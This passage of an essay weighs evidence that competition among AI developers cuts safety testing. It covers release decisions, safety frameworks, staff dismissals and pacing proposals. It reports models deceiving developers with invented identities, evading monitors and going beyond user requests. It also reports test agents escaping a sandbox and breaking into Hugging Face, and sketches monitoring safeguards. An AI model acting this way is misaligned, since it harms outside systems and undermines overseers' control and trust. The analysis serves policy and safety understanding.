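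These statements are compatible with the press reports, because a model that took many months to build can still come out two weeks early. The Verge's original report, which the website techyes reproduces, attributes the change of date to competitors but adds that OpenAI's planned dates often shift for other reasons, such as technical problems or a shortage of servers. Those problems could also explain the change, though they usually delay a release rather than bring it forward, as happened here.

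There is much less evidence that safety suffered. Some employees reportedly asked for a later date so that they could improve the model, according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*, a copy of a TechCrunch article. They may have wanted to improve its work on spreadsheets, for example, rather than its safeguards. Simo said the model was safer than earlier ones on nearly every measure. In the same briefing, OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026 while it worked on telling teenagers from adults. OpenAI was willing to delay this feature even while alarmed about a rival, although the code red may have diverted the people who would have finished it.

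The alarm also shows that executives can overestimate what they stand to lose. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Altman later said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared. OpenAI has declared such alarms more than once, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company does so whenever it wants everyone to focus on one thing.

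Google had its own code red in December 2022, after ChatGPT came out. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that Google had held back a chatbot because it "still had a lot of issues", and that in a different world the company would probably have launched it a few months later. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Pichai had little to gain from admitting that Google's product wasn't ready, so his account is better evidence than most public statements. But he seems to have meant mainly embarrassing answers, which Google had commercial reasons to avoid as a search company with a valuable reputation.

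### Outside testers in 2026

In July 2026, several outside testers complained that they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and hit its usage limits before finishing a large test.

Testers blamed other problems as well as the short testing time. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, wanted to build a harder hacking test from unpublished security flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the open market, so buying 20 for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so testers learn less from an extra week with a model than they did in 2023.

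Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thought that the windows were short and access was limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so a tester has to "stay on their good side". This also affects the evidence, since a tester who complains loudly about one company's three-day window may get none next time. The testers who spoke about their lost time didn't name the companies responsible.

OpenAI describes a more generous arrangement. It says it has given outside testers early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities, and has let several organisations read the models' written reasoning. Good access for a short time may be more useful than poor access for longer, but testers still need time to examine surprising results, think of an explanation and run another test.

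The complaints come from people who test the models, and they match what METR wrote about o3 a year earlier. But without company names or dates, nobody can check whether the shortest testing periods came just after a rival's launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Companies have also held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, with selected partners instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic wanted defenders to use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

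Anthropic gave up whatever the public would have paid for the model, but any lasting damage to its position is hard to find. It was at or near the top of the main rankings in June and had much higher revenue than OpenAI by the third quarter. The restricted release may even have helped by showing investors and large customers, a few months before the IPO, that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell openly.

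The best alternative explanation is a shortage of computing power. A large new model is expensive to run, and a company that can't serve millions of users loses little by limiting access to a few dozen partners. Both explanations could have been true at once.

A company also loses the least business by withholding a model when its rivals have nothing similar to sell, because customers can't go elsewhere. Withholding a model while OpenAI was already selling an equally capable one would be a better test of Anthropic's restraint.

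OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, and Altman told staff that the federal government had asked it to. The Information reports that he called this the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. The delay is evidence of what a government can get a developer to do, but it shows very little about what the developer would do alone.

### The Astra delays

OpenAI's decisions on its Astra models in August and September 2026 are the most interesting test of premise 5, because OpenAI's losses and need for investors gave it more reason to hurry than its main rivals had.

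On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on the first Astra model because it could not "rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It paused some internal work and delayed the wider release while it tightened security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). The model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September.

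The delay therefore lasted weeks, and the model still had serious problems afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, so the results don't show exactly how it would behave outside one. The institute's researchers still found them concerning.

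In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had found high levels of deception, and the model was too willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

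The timing was bad for OpenAI's business, because its annual conference for software developers was the next day. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, which led the Artificial Analysis index within a month. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but argues that no private company should make that decision.

The decision may have cost OpenAI roughly $230 million in sales. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, or $770 million a week, and was without the planned model for at most about six weeks before it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The estimate assumes that it lost 5 percent of its sales during that time. OpenAI was still selling a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which probably limited the loss. By comparison, a 1 percent fall in the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI wanted would have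 reduced it by $12.5 billion, more than fifty times as much.

Investors' reaction to the decision therefore mattered far more than the lost sales, and it could have been good or bad. A company without a new model looks weaker. But Jackson also saw signs that investors were already reacting badly to news about unsafe models, and a release followed by another break-in could have been much worse for the valuation.

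There are other reasons not to assume this was pure restraint. An agent that deceives its users and ignores its instructions is a bad product, so a company that cared only about money might have withheld it too. Politicians were also watching. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

The cancellation seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because OpenAI's own statement, issued just before a conference meant to sell its models, described its newest model as deceptive.

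The bigger limitation is that models can now be dangerous before release. In July 2026 a group of agents that OpenAI was still testing escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests. A developer can also keep a model from the public for three months while using it every day to build the next one. The developer would look cautious to customers, but its rivals would still face a competitor moving at full speed.

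For this reason, OpenAI's pause in training is better evidence against premise 5 than the cancelled release, provided the pause actually slowed its progress. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It also planned to build later models on the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, so the work on that model wasn't wasted.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

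Outsiders learn about rushed tests mostly from people inside or close to the companies, so it matters whether those people feel free to talk. Whether they do became a public dispute in October 2026.

On 8 October, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang published a four-page letter about their dismissal. OpenAI had dismissed the three, all members of its safety staff, around the start of the month. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

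Each described a different reason for losing their job. Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor, and believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

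OpenAI says an investigation found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that there was a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in. The company said in Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not disclosed exactly what the three researchers did.

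Both accounts could be partly true. A company that holds valuable secrets needs rules about them, and people who work with outside investigators have more chances to break those rules. If OpenAI usually warns product staff for similar violations instead of dismissing them, the researchers' account becomes much more believable.

A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the *New York Times*, had already accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of METR's audit and allowing METR and another organisation, Redwood, to see data from only one week of the agents' operation. The three researchers fear that their dismissal will become an excuse to limit METR's access further or end the audit.

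Even if the researchers are right about everything, the episode shows a conflict between a company's interests and its safety staff, which could happen in a monopoly, so it doesn't show that a rival caused anything. But it does weaken one possible argument against premise 5. If employees become afraid to talk, fewer stories like the one about o3 will come out, and a year without such stories will no longer be good evidence of careful testing.

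### Shares and speaking out

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

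Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. If his grant was typical of people hired in 2026 and vested evenly over four years, he gave up eight instalments, each worth roughly $1 million to $2 million at the IPO price.

Giving up that much makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though he could still be wrong. He also still has a financial interest in the race through his OpenAI shares, although he criticised OpenAI just as harshly. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which is his most useful statement for premise 5 and counts against it. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that people sometimes used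 excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead, which resembles the distrust among founders described earlier.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to lose about $1.7 million. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take anyone's vested shares.

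The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter arguing that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left within a few months that year. One of them, Jan Leike, who went to Anthropic, said that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

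*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports similar worries about Anthropic from three former employees and two other people who know the company well. They said it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Anthropic replies that it wants a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safe and show that careful work can succeed commercially. If that were happening, rivals should be copying its precautions voluntarily. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 looked like an example until Altman told his staff about the government's request.

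All this testimony comes from an unusual minority. Thousands of employees have said nothing in public, perhaps because they think their companies are careful, or perhaps because they hold millions of dollars in shares that they can't yet sell. People who resign in protest were also probably more worried than their colleagues from the start. Testimony about specific events, such as how many days a tester had to test o3, is therefore much more useful than testimony about a company's general attitude.

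### How strongly the cases support premise 5

| Case | Did competition change the timing? | Did safety work suffer? |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | Probably, according to anonymous sources | Probably, since METR confirms that it had little time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Unclear | The public got the results late, but the tests may have been sound |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Very probably, by a week or more | No good evidence |
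| Outside testers, July 2026 | Plausibly | Yes, for some testers |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not visibly | No, since Anthropic restricted access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No, OpenAI cancelled it despite strong rivals | No, the tests stopped the release |

The evidence on both questions is reasonably good only for o3. GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of a developer responding to a rival, but its early release may not have reduced safety. Together with the earlier launches of Bing chat and GPT-4o, these cases make it likely that competition has sometimes shortened testing, most clearly at OpenAI, which moderately supports premise 5. OpenAI has more former employees who talk to the press than most developers do, so the lack of similar stories about xAI or Meta is poor evidence that those companies were more careful.

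The cancelled Astra release shows that a developer under pressure does not always release its model. OpenAI held back a finished model when it was short of money and its main rival was doing better. But the wait was only six weeks, and it came just after a public scandal, when the government was paying close attention. A developer might find it much harder to wait six months while others sold something equally good.

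The evidence is weakest for wealth as a motive. Owning shares clearly affects who speaks and when, but no document or witness in these cases shows that someone shortened a test to raise a share price. Altman's code red was about losing users to Google, and the people who spoke about o3 mentioned rivals. These competitive motives would exist even if nobody at the company owned shares, though they are hard to separate from money when the company must keep impressing investors.

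## Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Outsiders usually have to rely on dates and anonymous sources to link a short test to a rival's launch. Clearer evidence comes from safety frameworks, which are companies' published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. Several companies state in theirs what they may do if a competitor is less careful.

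### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches High in hacking if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-protected systems, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a goal.

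Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because someone inside the company could misuse it or it could cause harm on its own. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, it must "halt further development".

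Staff run automated tests on each new model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, can ask for deeper tests, and judges whether the planned safeguards are enough. But it only makes recommendations, which the company's top leadership can reject. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

"Sufficiently" leaves a lot to the judgement of people who would lose money from a delay. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, says the 2025 version is better structured than the 2023 original, but that OpenAI rarely specifies how sure it must be that the safeguards work. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises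 this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the responsible team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### What the companies wrote about competitors

OpenAI published its current clause on rivals on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

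Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning competitors' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce anything at this step, so a careless competitor could make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI ever saying that it had relaxed a rule. Competitors may also look more careless than they are, because companies hide some details of their safeguards from attackers.

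For biological weapons, OpenAI avoids part of this problem by measuring how much more a model helps a novice than the tools available in 2021 did. If it compared each new model with today's tools, including rivals' chatbots, the added help might be so small that no model would ever count as dangerous.

Anthropic had a clause about rivals earlier. Its first policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if an ordinary competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that lowering them would add little to the risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

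Anthropic also used to promise that it would pause training if it did not have the required safeguards ready, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

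This is stronger evidence for premise 5 than most of the release decisions, because a company known for caution weakened its central promise and named competition as a reason. But Anthropic also justified the change by arguing that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. A company that wants to drop a burdensome promise may also prefer to blame its rivals rather than its own ambitions.

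The new condition would rarely apply for long, because leads have been short and rankings often differ on who is ahead. A company can sincerely call itself the leader when selling its model, yet doubt that it leads when leading would require a delay.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so not pausing doesn't prove it was careless.

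Google DeepMind's clause is broader than OpenAI's because it can apply even if no rival has released anything dangerous. In its framework of February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the rules "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that some precautions do little for society unless every developer takes them. For example, if only one company protects its model weights well, thieves can steal similar weights from another.

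Meta's framework, also from February 2025, depends on rivals indirectly. Meta would stop development if a model could "uniquely enable" one of several listed catastrophes and Meta could not reduce the danger. If a competitor had already published a model with the same ability, Meta's might no longer count as unique. xAI's framework of August 2025 instead set numerical limits, such as requiring its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biological and chemical questions. These limits don't loosen when a rival's do, but they can be lenient from the start. xAI required its model to lie less than half of the time on a test of honesty.

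### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rule

OpenAI had to apply its own rule for Critical models for the first time in the summer of 2026.

| Date | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
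| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and announced changes to the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI had not changed the rule before the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) uses the April 2025 definition of Critical and links to the announcement of that version. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewriting was still under way about two weeks before the release.

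The same version probably still applied in mid-November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical. OpenAI's list of announcements, *Safety*, includes no new framework between 7 October and 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at each stage, from isolated environments during research to monitoring after release.

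OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has applied alongside the older framework since May 2026. OpenAI wrote it to comply with Californian and European rules, and its top tier for hacking has the same definition as Critical in the older framework. OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework "remains the foundation" for its handling of the most serious risks. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them revise those frameworks, so a company can weaken its rule more easily than it can ignore it.

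Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on how strictly one reads it. On a strict reading, all work on Astra should have stopped on 7 August, or at the latest once OpenAI was confident of the rating, until the company had published a standard for Critical models. The 2025 framework does not contain one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists new controls, such as isolated test environments and encrypted weights, and describes a pause only for activities that did not yet meet them. On a looser reading, those controls were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. The wording allows both readings, and OpenAI chose the one that delayed its work less.

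OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work needs. Automated systems read the model's reasoning and check its actions, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. A less careful competitor could use that extra computing power to serve customers or do research.

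When OpenAI released Astra to the public, it at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to resist attempts to trick it into helping with attacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of such requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with the usual protections turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

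These results look better than those of the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran its own simulations and found more unauthorised attacks by Astra than by earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra, when told to, can sometimes evade the monitors OpenAI relies on to catch misbehaviour that training didn't prevent.

OpenAI was fairly cautious about the rating itself. Its own experts found that Astra could break into a well-protected browser. It took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some protections and another 12 to break into the official one. But Irregular, an outside testing company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a High rating, which would have spared it the stricter rules during development.

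Competition for staff may have encouraged this caution. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. A company that needs such people to build its next model has a commercial reason to keep its promises to them.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by saying that its own safeguards were sufficient, and did not invoke its clause on rivals. It published only a summary of the internal report behind that judgement, so outsiders can't tell how much weight, if any, the Safety Advisory Group gave to competitors' models. The case shows that a framework can delay a model and impose real costs, but also that a company has a lot of freedom when it writes the rule, interprets it and decides whether it has complied.

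### Honest exceptions, or the weakest firm's rule

Defenders of such clauses argue that a company that stops alone may lose its customers and researchers while the danger continues. Anthropic warned in its 2026 policy that if careful companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Defenders also consider it more honest to state in advance when a promise will lapse than to make an unconditional promise and break it under pressure. If a company publicly announced that it was lowering its safeguards because of a rival, that could also alert governments.

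The strength of this argument depends on the kind of harm. If criminals need only one capable model to attack a hospital, and a competitor has already published one that helps them, a second company adds little danger by loosening its safeguards against the same misuse. But suppose a careless company's model has a 2 percent chance of escaping control and causing a disaster. If a second company becomes equally careless, and its risk is separate from the first's, the total risk rises from 2 to almost 4 percent. OpenAI prepared for both kinds of harm with Astra. Read strictly, OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would almost never allow it to relax safeguards against a model that acts on its own.

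Critics reply that the clauses let the least careful developer set everyone's standard. Suppose outsiders could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and every company with such a clause must score 10 unless a competitor scores lower, in which case it need only stay one point above that competitor. If one developer without a clause scores 4, all the others may drop to 5 and still truthfully say that they are more careful than the developer that started the decline.

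A company that breaks an unconditional promise has to explain itself, as Anthropic did in 2026, while one that uses an exception can say it kept its word. OpenAI's duty to announce any change is therefore valuable, but the company has no such duty when it considers "baseline risk," which is a weakness.

### Two firms watching each other

Conditional rules can also keep safety standards from falling. Suppose two firms each decide whether to keep an expensive set of safeguards, and their yearly profits, after their own accident losses, are as follows.

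| Choices | This firm's profit |
|---|---|
| Only this firm drops the safeguards | $12 billion |
| Both keep them | $10 billion |
| Both drop them | $8 billion |
| Only the rival drops them | $6 billion |

If firm B promises to keep its safeguards whatever happens, firm A can earn $12 billion by dropping its own, instead of $10 billion by keeping them. If B will instead copy A immediately, A can expect only $8 billion from dropping its safeguards, so it keeps them. B's threat to drop its safeguards if A does therefore keeps them in place at both firms.

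As in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the threat works only if B finds out soon enough. For every month that A hides that it has dropped its safeguards, it earns about $0.33 billion more than if B had copied it at once. After six months, this makes up for the $2 billion A loses by ending the arrangement, so A drops its safeguards if it expects to stay hidden for longer than that. The threat also fails against a firm that ignores the danger or is desperate for cash. Such a firm might value the outcome in which both drop their safeguards at $11 billion. It would drop its own, B would follow to avoid earning only $6 billion, and the public would face two firms without safeguards instead of one.

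If neither firm has the safeguards yet and each promises to adopt them only after the other does, both can wait forever, earning $8 billion a year each. Google DeepMind's clause creates this risk if other developers adopt similar ones. B could break the deadlock by adopting the safeguards for a three-month trial and promising to continue only if A joins. A would earn $10 billion over the year by joining at once but only $9 billion by holding out, so it should join. If A refused anyway, the trial would cost B $0.5 billion.

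OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's is better than simply copying the rival. Suppose two firms follow the one-point rule and see each other's safeguards accurately. If both start at 10, neither may lower its safeguards first. If both start at 4, each has to be above the other, so they climb until they reach 10.

If each firm underestimates the other's safeguards by two points, both will keep lowering their own while believing they are the more careful one. B sees A's 10 as an 8 and lowers its own score to 9. A sees that 9 as a 7 and drops to 8, B then drops to 7, and the decline continues. An error of half a point would cause no decline because it is smaller than the one-point margin. OpenAI's promise to rigorously confirm a rival's conduct is therefore as important as its promise to stay ahead on safeguards, and it can keep neither without knowing far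 more about its rivals' safeguards than they usually publish.

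## Calls for common limits, and other ways to change the incentive

An AI company may want to wait, but only if its competitors do too. In 2026, more than a thousand people at competing AI companies, including some of their leaders, asked the US government to help make that possible.

### Requests from inside the race

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and make progress too fast for anyone to control, while "intense competitive pressure" kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, such as ways to check that every developer is complying, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

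AI staff have asked the US for a way to pace AI. Their request had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. These people help set the pace of the race, so their view of the pressure is worth taking seriously, but signing did not commit them to anything.

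In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that every developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. He also wanted developers in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek a wider agreement that would include authoritarian states.

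Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the September call to slow frontier AI development, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Policymakers had mixed reactions, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Some lawmakers wanted further measures, including liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026).

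On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

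### Sincere request or regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sceptics had already read the company's warnings about self-improving AI as a business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

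A selfish company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, one of the researchers behind the budget model of the race to AGI, makes this point in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A common rule lets a firm spend more on safety without falling behind its rivals, so the firm may support the rule for profit alone. But members of a price-fixing cartel also sincerely want every member to comply. A firm's sincerity doesn't show that a rule is good for the public, so it helps to look at who would lose from it.

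Fixed costs favour big companies. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, audits costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1 percent of its revenue, but 10 percent of the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $500 million. A proposal that exempts small developers until their models become comparably dangerous is therefore less likely to be a way for big companies to protect themselves. An exemption for models that a company uses only internally would be more suspicious, because the leaders have the most to gain from such models.

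The 60-to-90-day wait that Anthropic proposed would burden Anthropic itself. The company with the best unreleased model gains the most from using it to develop the next one, and Anthropic led the main rankings in November. But if every company waits equally long, the leading company also stays ahead for longer.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter. Until its rivals had to join in, a company that feared losing ground would choose a short wait, as would one that wanted cheap publicity. The six-week training delay looks more expensive, but Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the news. That made each founder roughly $1.7 billion richer on paper. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that investors punish restraint.

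Lobbying is a better test than essays, because Congress votes on the text of bills. In October *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

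Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges Anthropic's leaked draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is now. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put the company on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it promised changes.

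Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft only put Anthropic's older proposals into legal language, and that the company's ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but finds it inadequate. Anthropic had published those proposals in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asks that any override of state laws be "surgical". But Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after legislating on it, so a weak law could delay a stronger one for years.

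Amodei takes a tougher line in his November essay. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he says that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits (passages quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If Anthropic's lobbyists now ask for the same things, that will be good evidence of sincerity.

Other companies should face the same test. Altman endorsed the September call, but OpenAI's president had helped fund Leading the Future, the political network that wants light regulation. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, and Meta spends more on federal lobbying than Anthropic does. The requests Meta's lobbyists make are better evidence of the company's position than one employee's signature.

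### What one company achieves by slowing down alone

Gan estimates what would happen if one of three racing companies slowed on its own to the pace that the best common rule would set. Its rivals would cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. A common rule would lower that chance to 6 percent, so one company slowing on its own would achieve about 27 percent of that reduction.

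Most of the danger remains because each company causes only a third of it. If the rivals didn't slow down, Gan's formulas would give a 61 percent chance of catastrophe, and their partial slowdown lowers that by another four points. A company that chooses milder restraint, cutting its own share to 10 percent, lowers the chance only to 68 percent, while the same limit on all three would lower it to 52.

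The company that slows down finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in 80. The table applies Gan's formulas to the earlier example, in which the prize is $300 billion and each company is worth $100 billion without it. The dollar amounts account for the chance of catastrophe and the cost of waiting.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of the company that slows first | Expected value of each rival |
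|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | about $50 billion | about $50 billion |
| One slows alone | 57% | about $40 billion | about $100 billion |
| A common rule binds all three | 6% | about $160 billion | about $160 billion |

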